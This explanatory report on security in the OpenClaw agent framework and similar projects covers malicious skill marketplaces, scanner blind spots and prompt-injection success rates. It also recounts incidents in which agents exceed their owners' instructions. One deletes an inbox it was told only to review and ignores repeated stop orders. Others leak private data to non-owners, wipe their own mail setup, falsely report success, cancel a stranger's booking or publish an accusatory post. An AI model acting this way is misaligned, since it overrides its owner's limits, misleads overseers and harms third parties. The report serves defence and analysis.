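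Snyk's researchers ran an automated scan of 3,984 skills and found that 283 (7.1 percent) exposed credentials. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) states that these were working skills, not malware. Their developers had told the agent to handle API keys, passwords or card numbers as ordinary text, which is sent to the company running the model and can remain in the logs.

Koi's 11.9 percent therefore covers malicious skills, while Snyk's 7.1 percent covers careless ones, so the figures shouldn't be added together and the lower one isn't evidence of progress. The remedies differ too, since ClawHub should remove a skill that steals passwords but could ask the author of one that leaks data through carelessness to fix it.

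Snyk did look for malice in a separate study of 3,984 skills, and its human reviewers confirmed that 76 were malicious. That is at least 1.9 percent of the total, since they reviewed only hundreds of skills by hand. Snyk reports that its most serious detectors caught 90 to 100 percent of the confirmed cases, but it designed them around behaviour seen in real malicious skills, so this is little evidence of how well they would catch a new kind. Snyk describes the 3,984 skills in one place as all of ClawHub and in another as ClawHub plus skills.sh, a rival marketplace. Both companies used their findings to promote their own scanners.

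### The screening announced on 7 February

VirusTotal had been watching the same wave of malware. On 2 February, in *From Automation to Infection* (2026), VirusTotal reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. The screening that OpenClaw announced five days later worked as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one archive, along with details of the publisher and earlier versions.
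2. It computes a hash of the archive, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.
3. It looks for that fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package, ClawHub gets the verdict at once.
4. Otherwise it uploads the package for analysis. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and any scripts and summarises what they do, for example whether they download outside code or touch sensitive data.
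5. ClawHub automatically approves a skill that the model considers benign. It puts a warning on a suspicious skill but leaves it available, and it blocks downloads of a malicious one.
6. It scans every active skill again each day.

Screening relies mostly on the model's analysis, because a fingerprint can only identify exact copies. Daily scans help when VirusTotal has new information about an old package. They help much less when a skill fetches its instructions from another website each time it runs, because the instructions can change while the package stays the same. Snyk found this kind of outside dependency in 2.9 percent of ClawHub's skills and in 21 percent of those it had confirmed as malicious.

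OpenClaw called the screening "not a silver bullet" and told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. It explained that a skill that uses plain language to make an agent do harm "won't trigger a virus signature". A carefully written prompt injection would not be in a threat database either. The project later added ClawScan, its own model-based review, and announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

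### What got past the scanners

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked (Fadilpašić, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, 25 June 2026). OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

Two of the skills, published on 17 May, installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used the same lure as more than 300 of the skills in Koi's audit, yet ClawHub had passed one and given no verdict on the other. This is the most worrying result, because the method had been public for over three months. A third skill was built to evade scanners. Another security company, JFrog, had exposed it in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

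The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without editing the skill. The other had many people's agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a token. An antivirus engine would detect nothing in either, because the harm came from the agent serving someone else's interests instead of its user's.

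Five skills are very few in a marketplace of around 65,000, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many it examined, so its finding gives no rate. Koc, the foundation's chief architect, and his co-authors report that on 31 May ClawHub's own screening rated 61.9 percent of skills clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent, or 206 skills, malicious. That last figure is far below Koi's 11.9 percent, and some of the improvement is surely real, since ClawHub had removed or blocked the skills from the early campaigns. But it leaves out any malicious skills the screening missed, and Koc and his co-authors make no claim about how common malicious skills are.

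Xiong and Zhang ran a better test, in which two reviewers with software security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The reviewers flagged 69 skills. The table compares their judgement with ClawHub's three scanners, with results weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the 180 were sampled. Static analysis searches files for known dangerous patterns without running them.

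| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags that it caught | Share of its own flags that the reviewers shared |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based scanner | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged 24 percent. They flagged anything that deserved a closer human look, including privacy and financial concerns. This category is much wider than malice, so these results don't show that the best scanner misses 39 percent of malware. The pool was also small and unusual, because it contained only skills whose files still matched an archive from 20 March.

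Xiong and Zhang had that archive only because they copied the public repository of skill files before it went offline between March and June. ClawHub also stopped showing users' comments. These changes are a problem for the public-hardening view, which depends on outsiders being able to inspect the marketplace. Koc and colleagues partly made up for the lost access by releasing a cleaned copy of the 67,453 skills. Users did little checking of their own, however. In June, 78 percent of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

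Scanning also can't protect a skill's name. A CVE entry published in September, and reproduced by stack.watch, describes a flaw in how ClawHub recorded ownership. A skill belonging to an organisation stayed tied to the account that first published it, so someone who had since lost their role there could still transfer, delete or restore the skill and take over a name that users trusted. ClawHub's developers deployed a fix on 11 September, about two weeks before the entry appeared. The same update fixed a flaw in the reporting system that had let a few ordinary accounts hide anyone's skill from ClawHub's catalogue without a moderator's decision.

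Later reports suggest that attackers have kept adapting. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, October 2026) drew on 35,878 submitted skills. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a November report from the security company Acronis. The 575 figure is comparable with Koi's 341 only if both cover the same period. If it is a running total, it could include skills that ClawHub removed in February.

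Vercel's rival marketplace, skills.sh, has also hosted malicious skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills, left them harmless until they had built up installations, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installations, though that count can include the same person many times. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described a malicious copy that was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

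### Missed malware and wrongly flagged authors

Stricter scanners could catch more malicious skills on ClawHub, but they would also wrongly flag more honest authors' skills. In its review of the period to the end of April, OpenClaw reported that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

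A scanner that catches more malicious skills can also wrongly flag more harmless ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that authors submit 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. A lenient scanner catches 60 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. A strict scanner catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Illustrative result | Lenient scanner | Strict scanner |
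|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught | 60 | 90 |
| Malicious skills missed | 40 | 10 |
| Honest skills wrongly flagged | 99 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 62% | 92% |

The strict scanner stops 30 more malicious skills but wrongly flags 891 more legitimate ones, about 30 for each additional malicious skill it stops. If every affected author appeals and each appeal takes ten minutes, the moderators' work rises from about 16 hours to 165. But the median skill on ClawHub had 515 downloads in June, and at that rate stopping the 30 additional malicious skills would prevent some 15,000 downloads of malware.

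As a compromise, ClawHub warns about doubtful skills and blocks only those it considers malicious. A wrong warning harms an author less than a wrong block. But more than a third of the marketplace's skills carry warnings, so a user who heeded them all would miss many good skills, and a user who gets used to dismissing them will eventually dismiss a correct one. Koc and colleagues mention a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that the system marked as suspicious because its description left out some of the ways it could receive commands. The warning was reasonable, but a user could easily mistake it for an accusation.

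Adding more scanners doesn't solve the problem, because somebody must decide how to combine their results. At the end of May, 52.8 percent of all skills had a flag from at least one of the three scanners that Koc and colleagues compared, but only 0.7 percent had flags from all three. Results also depend on how each scanner is set. In March, *Context Matters* (2026) found that VirusTotal flagged 36 percent of the ClawHub skills it had checked, but by the end of May the figure was 8 percent. New skills are unlikely to have been that much cleaner, so the threshold for a flag had probably changed.

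### What browser extension stores add to screening

Browser makers have faced this problem for longer and do not rely on screening alone. Google reviews extensions before listing them in the Chrome Web Store. Chrome shows the user an extension's more sensitive permissions at installation, and requires approval again if an update needs significantly more. Google can also disable a malicious extension in browsers that already have it.

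Screening still lets a lot through. Koc and colleagues cite research that found many rule-breaking browser extensions resembled ones reviewers had already dealt with, and stayed available after they were discovered. They also cite a study of more than 90,000 Amazon Alexa add-ons, which found that developers could change how an add-on behaved after it passed review. Permission prompts are also a weak filter, because many useful extensions ask for access to every website and people grant it.

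The extension system limits the damage when review fails. An extension without permission for a banking site cannot read that site, even if its code tries to. The security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted by The Hacker News, contrasts this partial isolation with agents, which work with all the privileges their owners grant. He argues that a malicious skill may compromise every system for which the agent has credentials, whereas a malicious extension compromises one.

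Removal is also less effective for skills. After Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills in the credential-stealing campaign, Zenity, the company that had found them, warned that people who had installed one were still at risk until they deleted it themselves.

ClawHub could fairly easily list each skill's permissions, but OpenClaw would have to enforce them. Chrome can trace a request to the extension that made it, whereas OpenClaw cannot determine whether a skill or the owner's message led to a tool call. If a stranger's skill ran in a separate agent, with its own sandbox and only the accounts the skill needs, OpenClaw would not have to work out which text prompted the call.

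## Failures in personal accounts that a patch does not remove

Running a stranger's skill in a separate agent limits what an attacker can steal, but some owners have lost control of their mail and messages without any attacker. Harm in a personal account can come from a coding flaw, prompt injection or a mistaken action by the model. A coding flaw is a faulty check in the software, such as the one that made the gateway treat strangers as local users. In prompt injection, hostile text in an email, a web page or a malicious skill causes harm even when the code works as written. A mistaken action happens when the model misreads, loses or goes beyond an honest request from its owner.

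Only a coding flaw can be patched in the usual sense, with a correction that protects everyone who installs it. Better models, tighter permissions and approval steps can make harm from hostile text and mistaken actions rarer or less severe, but no code fix guarantees that a model will interpret the next email correctly.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. She had used it for weeks to sort a small test inbox, her "toy inbox," before giving it her real one in February 2026. Her instruction, which Willison reproduced on 23 February, was to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and it ended, "don't action until I tell you to."

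A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This has to hold the conversation, the framework's instructions and everything the agent reads, in this case emails. When the window fills up, the runtime replaces older material with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction disappeared in the process. That instruction was the only thing restraining the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards some of the detail.

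OpenClaw already had a precaution against such losses. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, who were using the program that same month, report in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) that it prompts the model to save important information to its memory files before compaction. But the model has to identify what is important. If Yue had put her instruction in a memory file herself, it would probably have survived.

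Her explanation does not fully account for the agent's actions, because she had asked only for suggestions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Later accounts, such as Krebs on Security (2026), rely on her posts and screenshots. Compaction is the likely cause, but this is her own diagnosis, and nobody seems to have checked it against the agent's logs.

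The screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it. Windows Central reported that hundreds of emails were gone by then. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have recovered many of them, but she doesn't mention doing so in her quoted posts.

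The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously describes an attempt to delete the mail. The database, a public collection of harms involving AI, added the entry on 18 June, almost four months later. Failures like this one need to be recorded in such a collection because CVE numbers are for flaws in code.

Yue had in effect tried a form of staged access, and it misled her. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had gained her trust on small tasks. But the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so in weeks of good results the agent never faced the condition that caused the failure. She called it a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make because an owner rarely knows which difference between the trial and the real task will matter.

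Afterwards the agent apologised and reported that it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. That rule should survive the next compaction, but the model could still fail to follow it. It also protects only Yue, because a note in one agent's memory doesn't reach other owners as a software release does.

### The stop-phrase release

Yue could have stopped the agent from her phone with a single word. At the time, OpenClaw ended a task without calling the model if the whole incoming message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Capitalization did not matter, but a message with any extra word, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", did not match. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue about the plain "stop" afterwards. A person watching their mail disappear is unlikely to guess that adding the program's name makes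 the command fail.

OpenClaw's developers first added fourteen phrases to the list, in a change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. Two of them, "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", matched Yue's messages word for word. The software also began to ignore punctuation at the end of a message. The developers included a test to ensure that "Do not do that" still had no effect.

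They reversed that last choice before the release. The notes for version 2026.2.24 list the exact phrase "do not do that" as a trigger, along with stop words in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic (OpenClaw, 2026). Any of Yue's three orders would now end the task. OpenClaw's update feed dates the version to 25 February, two days after Willison's post.

Judging by the timing and the matching words, the developers were very likely responding to Yue, but neither the code change nor the release notes mention her or her inbox.

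The release is an improvement because the software acts on a stop phrase directly, without relying on the model to interpret it. It also supports the public-hardening view, since one embarrassing post apparently led to a better emergency stop for every updated installation within days.

However, a stop phrase helps only after the owner has noticed the damage. An updated agent could still lose the same instruction and start deleting the same mail while the owner is asleep. The message must also match a listed phrase exactly, and "Stop deleting my email", which an owner might naturally write, is not on the list. The developers have a good reason to require an exact match, because an agent that halted at every sentence containing "stop" would abandon its work when the owner asked about a bus stop.

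OpenClaw's later documentation, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, adds "halt" to the list but omits "wait", one of the original six. Its instructions also have owners ask the agent to end background processes that a task has started. At least for those processes, the emergency stop again depends on the model.

The developers have worked on the memory problem too. *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, describes how earlier versions broke down as conversations grew, so users had to explain the background again every few days. OpenClaw 2.0 introduced a feature called Active Memory to address this. Better memory should make the model less likely to lose an instruction, but withholding a permission is still a stronger safeguard than an instruction the model remembers.

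### A dating profile its owner had not requested

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do. According to an Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2026), the agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental site where agents look for dates for their owners, and began screening candidates. The profile described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool "just because you mentioned a problem". Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

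Yue's agent lost a limit she had set, but Luo apparently never set one. An instruction to join other platforms can reasonably include a dating site, so a developer has no faulty check to find. A human assistant would probably have asked first, because a dating profile is more personal than a forum account. A stop phrase would not have helped, because Luo didn't know there was anything to stop. Requiring his approval before the agent opened an account in his name would have prevented the incident.

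### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when many people besides the owner can talk to an agent. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the researchers' own), storage that lasted between sessions, and access to email and Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

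The paper presents eleven main cases, most of them failures. Agents often followed requests from people who were not their owners. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine. Another withheld a social security number at first but disclosed it in a later exchange, together with bank details. Agents also started background jobs with no end point and reported success. In five further cases, the agents mostly resisted. One refused to forge the sender of an email however the researcher framed the request, and another rejected more than fourteen variations of an attempt to persuade it to ignore its restrictions.

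In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so when pressed further it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Steinberger objects to how the study presents these results. In OpenClaw's account of how it got safer, he writes that the researchers ran the agents "in sudo mode" (with full administrator rights), disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if this were what ordinary users get. He adds that the paper has since gained a short acknowledgement, but the headlines have not changed.

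Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that, in contrast to the default settings, their agents had unrestricted use of the command line and tools, and in some cases administrator rights. They also acknowledge that the set-up ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should have no direct access to an agent's chat channels. They call the result a "homebrewed" system for many users.

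Steinberger is right that the study doesn't show what a new owner gets on the first day. Under OpenClaw's single-operator model, most of the attackers should never have been able to message the agents. But his complaint about sandboxing is weak, because OpenClaw's own sandbox is off by default. The virtual machines arguably gave the researchers' computers more protection than a standard installation gives an owner's laptop. Some of the failures also didn't depend on shared access. A private agent that reports a deletion it hasn't completed would mislead a careful owner just as easily.

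Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix, such as the missing tool for deleting email, from those that come from how current agents work. They put prompt injection in the second group because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

The paper also describes a repair that no advisory would list. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers reworded the instruction over several days and finally restricted it to unread mail. They compare this to ordinary debugging and patching, but their patch was a sentence in one agent's instructions, so another owner with the same problem would have to work out the fix again.

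### How often models follow planted instructions

*Agents of Chaos* gives no general failure rate because it aimed to show that serious failures exist. It does give a rough figure for one case, in which an agent running Kimi K2.5 had accepted a set of written rules that someone other than its owner could edit. The agent refused to act on the planted rules about half the time, but it eventually complied every time after the researcher revised them, sometimes in response to its refusals.

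The 2026 contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite was far larger and produced much lower attack success rates for models released in 2025. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 138 for an even chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 0.5 percent (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.995), and eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 8.5 percent. Someone who can send email automatically could easily make that many attempts.

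These estimates may be too high, because an attack that has failed once will often fail again, which makes repeated attempts less useful than the calculation assumes, and a spam filter may stop some of them. They may also be too low, because the contest counted an attack only if the agent also hid it from the user. An owner whose private mail has gone to a stranger gains little from seeing it mentioned in the reply. Attackers also do much better once they adapt to a defence, as the researcher in the laboratory did by revising the rules.

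The choice of model matters. *ClawTrap* (2026) tested OpenClaw agents with web pages that had false content inserted in transit. In two demonstrations, weaker models often trusted the false content, while stronger ones were better at noticing the problem and responding safely. Two demonstrations can't establish a rate, but the results are consistent with the large gap between models in the contest. An owner who switches to a cheaper model may unknowingly lose some of this resistance to false content.

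Better models may not solve the whole problem, because some hostile requests look exactly like honest ones. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) collected more than 1,200 rounds of hostile interaction with OpenClaw and similar agents. The agents often treated the early steps of an attack, such as exploring a machine's contents, as ordinary troubleshooting. An owner with a broken printer might make the same request. A stronger model can reject such a request only if the surrounding text shows who is asking or why.

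### What approvals, narrow credentials and isolation achieve

An approval step enforced by the software would have protected Yue's mail, because compaction can remove a sentence from the conversation but can't remove the software's block on deletion. Approval also helps against hostile text, provided the owner checks what they are approving and notices problems such as an unfamiliar recipient.

However, the request for approval has to reach the right person. The agent that wiped its mail set-up in *Agents of Chaos* asked for confirmation first, but it asked the researcher who wanted the email deleted, without its owner's knowledge.

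Narrow credentials need less attention from the owner. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with a token that only reads mail. Such a token would have prevented her accident, no matter what the model had forgotten. An agent that can only read mail can still leak it if it has another way to send text out. OpenClaw blocks one such route by default. A task tied to Telegram cannot send messages through Discord unless the owner allows it. This restriction is similar to the same-origin policy in browsers, but more limited.

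An agent framework can also keep keys from the model. Steinberger reports that OpenClaw has been replacing stored secrets with references so that the credentials don't end up in prompts, logs or transcripts. Hostile text can't make a model repeat a key it has never received, but it may still make the agent use the key.

Another option is tool filtering, which hides the tools that a task doesn't need. Wang and colleagues note in their review of AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for testing agents under attack, that filtering can make agents less useful. An agent without a sending tool can safely summarise mail but can't reply to it. If it needs another tool halfway through a task, it has to stop and ask.

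Isolation limits how far the damage spreads. The virtual machines in *Agents of Chaos* kept the agents away from the researchers' personal files, but the agents still disclosed private emails to people who should not have had them, because each agent could still reach its own mailbox. Steinberger advises groups to use separate agents and credentials for people who don't trust each other, and to turn on sandboxing. These measures would have stopped most of the attacks in the study, but they would not have helped Yue, who was apparently the only person giving her agent orders.

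### Which harms can be undone

All these limits slow the owner down or add some inconvenience, so they are most worthwhile for actions that are hard to reverse. The table is a judgement about ordinary cases.

| What the agent does | How the owner can undo it | What may remain | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a bad draft | Delete the draft | Nothing | Owner |
| Deletes an email | Restore it from the trash or a backup | A missed deadline or reply | Owner, and people waiting for an answer |
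| Sends a message | Usually can't, once someone has read it | What the recipient now knows or thinks | Recipient, and anyone the message mentions |
| Leaks a key | Cancel the key and replace it | Whatever a thief copied or spent first | Owner, and anyone whose data the key unlocked |
| Makes a payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The money, if they refuse | Owner, and sometimes the bank |
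| Publishes a profile or post | Take it down | Copies, and what readers believed | The person it describes |

An agent that writes drafts for its owner to send provides much of the benefit of one that sends messages itself, at little risk. For other actions, recovery depends on how soon the owner notices the mistake. A false report of success is especially harmful because an owner who has read that a task went well has no reason to check the trash before its contents are permanently deleted after 30 days.

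Many of the harms that owners can't undo fall on other people. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used OpenClaw to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). Boyd could disconnect the agent, but his contacts had already received the messages.

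Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, was not using an agent himself. In February he turned down a code change from an account that ran on OpenClaw, and the account published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), a page that collects his blog entries on the program, recounts the episode. Willison thinks an agent could have done this by itself but points out that its operator could just as easily have told it to. The account later posted an apology, but some people who read the accusation may not see it.

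In August, Willison quoted an agent whose user was fourth on a waiting list at an Australian gym. The booking website didn't check whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. As a test, the agent cancelled the place of the first person in the queue, then told its user that they had moved up to third. The coding flaw was in the gym's website, so no OpenClaw release could fix it. Agents that try many ways to complete a task are likely to come across unpatched flaws in other websites, even when their users don't want to attack anyone.

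June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, learned from Agence France-Presse's reporting that her photographs were on a MoltMatch profile under another name. She had no agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, told the agency that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account on X. This looks more like human misuse than an agent's mistake. The profile had nine matches, which suggests the deception also wasted the time of people looking for a date.

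None of these outsiders could install an update, shorten an allowlist or text a stop phrase. Shapira and colleagues ask who is at fault when an agent destroys its owner's mail set-up at somebody else's request. They leave the question open, but their candidates include the person who asked, the owner who set no access controls, the framework's developers and the company that trained the model. Someone who wants a correction may not know whom to ask. Shambaugh didn't know who operated the account, so he had to ask publicly for the operator to contact him, and he offered to let them stay anonymous.

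## Whether other open-source agent projects follow the same course

OpenClaw's fame attracted researchers who wanted to find its flaws, and companies such as OpenAI and NVIDIA helped fix them. Few open-source projects get that much attention, so OpenClaw's record may not be typical of agent software. AutoGPT, LangChain, Langflow and Hermes Agent are useful comparisons because each has a public record of flaws and repairs.

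That record includes a list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw to the list when the flaw has a CVE number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. US federal agencies must then deal with the flaw by a deadline.

### AutoGPT and LangChain

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT in March 2023. It let OpenAI's GPT-4 model split a goal into steps, search the web and run code. The project received more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks. By default, AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command. OpenClaw, released almost three years later, had a looser default.

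Three CVE records from July 2023 describe AutoGPT's first serious flaws, all fixed in version 0.4.3. Two could let code escape the folder or container meant to hold it. The third let misleading text appear in the window where the user approved commands. OpenClaw later had a different flaw that, like the third, could lead users to approve something they had never meant to allow. According to vuln.today's *Openclaw*, a reaction to an ordinary Signal message could count as approval of a waiting command until version 2026.7.1.

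LangChain, which Harrison Chase started in October 2022, is a library of parts for building agents and other programs around language models. One part answered arithmetic questions by running Python code that the model wrote, so a planted instruction could make it run harmful code. A CVE record for the flaw appeared in April 2023, some weeks after users raised the danger on the project's issue tracker. The developers switched to a calculator that accepts only arithmetic.

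They also changed some defaults. In mid-2023 they moved several risky components into a separate experimental package, and from 2024 programmers had to turn on certain functions through settings with "dangerous" in their names. But in December 2025 a researcher reported a critical flaw in LangChain's core that could expose API keys and other secrets. The developers fixed it in under three weeks and changed the affected function so that it no longer reads secrets from the program's environment by default. OpenClaw's history is much the same. Its developers repair flaws quickly and occasionally make a default safer, but then a serious flaw appears somewhere else.

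### Langflow

Langflow is a visual tool for connecting models, data and other software into agents, and people usually run it on a server. IBM bought Langflow's owner, DataStax, in 2025 and now receives Langflow's vulnerability reports. The newsletter tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* cites a Censys finding that the number of Langflow servers exposed to the internet grew by 169 percent, apparently over nine months. This figure measures exposure more directly than use, but it suggests that Langflow was spreading fast.

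The first Langflow flaw on CISA's list let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in. Researchers reported it in February 2025, and version 1.3.0 fixed it at the end of March. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the public record to 7 April and CISA's listing to 5 May. Social media posts that Intruder collected in November 2026, more than a year and a half after the fix, describe an attacker using the flaw on a decoy server to look for AI keys, so somebody still expected to find unpatched servers.

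Another Langflow flaw also let outsiders run code without an account. CISA listed it on 25 March 2026 and gave agencies until 8 April to deal with it (GCVE, 2026). The fix seems to have reached ordinary users in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to 14 April. If so, the deadline passed before agencies could install a fixed version, and they had to protect their servers another way or stop using them.

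The slowest change was to a default setting in Langflow that logged in every visitor as an administrator. Langflow's own code included a warning that only developers should use it. Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) connects automatic login to a flaw that attackers were exploiting, which CISA had added to its list on 4 August. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), the setting stayed on by default until version 1.13.0 came out on 22 October, eleven weeks after CISA listed the flaw. By comparison, OpenClaw removed its option to run a gateway without authentication five days after the first reports of exposed gateways.

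Version 1.13.0 also fixed two critical flaws present in every release since 1.0.0. IBM described one in its bulletin as an incomplete fix for an earlier automatic-login problem. IBM has the money to pay for fixes, but its ownership did not get this default changed before attackers exploited it.

### Hermes Agent

Of the four projects, Hermes Agent is the most similar to OpenClaw. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes a free program that people run on their own machines and reach through Telegram, WhatsApp, email and other channels. The program keeps a lasting memory and writes its own skills. Adversa AI's *Hermes Agent Security Risks* adds that it assumes a single operator, has that person's access to files and commands, and runs skills from a public marketplace.

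Hermes Agent had a written security policy within months of its release. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), from April, asks for private reports that identify the faulty lines of code and explain how to reproduce the problem. Like OpenClaw, the project pays no bounties.

But private reporting works only if maintainers respond. In late April, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7112* (2026) described a faulty login check. The project had been told about it through a proposed code change but had not responded. The flaw was hard to exploit and was rated low to medium in severity. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10224* (2026) describes a flaw published in June that could let an outsider overload the program, and states that the maintainers did not respond to the person who found it. In both cases, a method of attack was already public.

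This seems to have been common. *NousResearch hermes-agent Vulnerabilities* lists 19 CVE records, all with known public exploits, while one tracker lists such exploits for 40 of OpenClaw's 680 records. Unanswered reports may be part of the reason. The hermes-agent maintainers did better with a high-severity flaw in September, which vuln.today lists with a patch already available.

| | AutoGPT | LangChain | Langflow | Hermes Agent |
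|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in use | Over 100,000 stars within weeks in 2023 | Over 100,000 stars by the end of 2025 | Exposed servers up 169% | No reliable figure |
| First serious disclosure | July 2023 | April 2023 | April 2025, for the first flaw on CISA's list | April 2026, rated low to medium |
| Time to a fix | Fixed before the CVE records appeared | Weeks in 2023, under three weeks in December 2025 | One to two months in 2025 | No response to the April report by publication |
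| Changed defaults | Approval was on from the start | Risky functions need explicit permission | Automatic login off from October 2026 | Unclear |
| Exploitation | Researchers' demonstrations | Researchers' demonstrations | Six flaws on CISA's list | Researchers' demonstrations, none on the list |
| Who paid for security work | Outside researchers, with fixes by the project | LangChain's company, including bounties | IBM | Nous Research, without bounties |

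### CVE counts and real attacks

OpenClaw has far more CVE records than Langflow, but Langflow has seen much more documented exploitation. The totals for OpenClaw vary by tracker. Besides the count of 680, Watchstack's *openclaw* gives 992 by mid-June, while vuln.today gives 695 with entries up to 30 September. Some trackers include related products such as ClawHub, which may explain part of the difference.

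| Project | CVE records | On CISA's exploited list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 680 to 992, depending on the tracker | None by mid-June, and none marked among the newest entries in late September |
| Langflow | 18 in August | 6 in August, and still 6 on 30 October |
| Hermes Agent | 19 or 41, depending on the tracker | None |

The number of CVE records a program has depends on how many flaws it contains, what share of them people find, and what share of those get a record. Suppose one program has 1,000 flaws, but its maintainers ignore most reports, so only 20 flaws get records. Another has 300 flaws, and active reviewers record 200 of them. The second program has ten times as many records but fewer than a third as many flaws, and most of its known flaws probably have fixes.

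Cataloguing can quickly change a project's flaw count, as it did for Langflow. On 28 and 29 October, IBM published records for 33 Langflow flaws, according to The Hacker News. Adding them to the August total makes 51 and cuts the share on CISA's list from a third to about 12 percent, though publishing the records made no server safer.

But the difference in exploitation is probably real. Several of Langflow's exploited flaws needed no account, and Langflow often runs on servers that anyone can reach. Most of the OpenClaw flaws that vuln.today lists for late September require an attacker to have some access already, such as permission to message the agent. An ordinary OpenClaw gateway also accepts connections only from its own machine. Criminals who wanted OpenClaw users' passwords could get them more easily through malicious skills, which don't get CVE numbers.

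CISA's list also misses some flaws that attackers try to exploit. CrowdSec recorded 275 internet addresses trying to exploit another Langflow flaw in the second half of August. The flaw could expose the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens, so owners had to replace the key as well as update. CISA had not listed the flaw by 27 August, although Langflow had fixed it and the advisory had been public for five months. CrowdSec could not tell whether any attempt succeeded. Most of the addresses belonged to one cloud provider, so there may have been only a few attackers.

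A few days later, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that could be exploited without an account. CISA's total for Langflow did not change over the next two months, so its list apparently still omitted this flaw.

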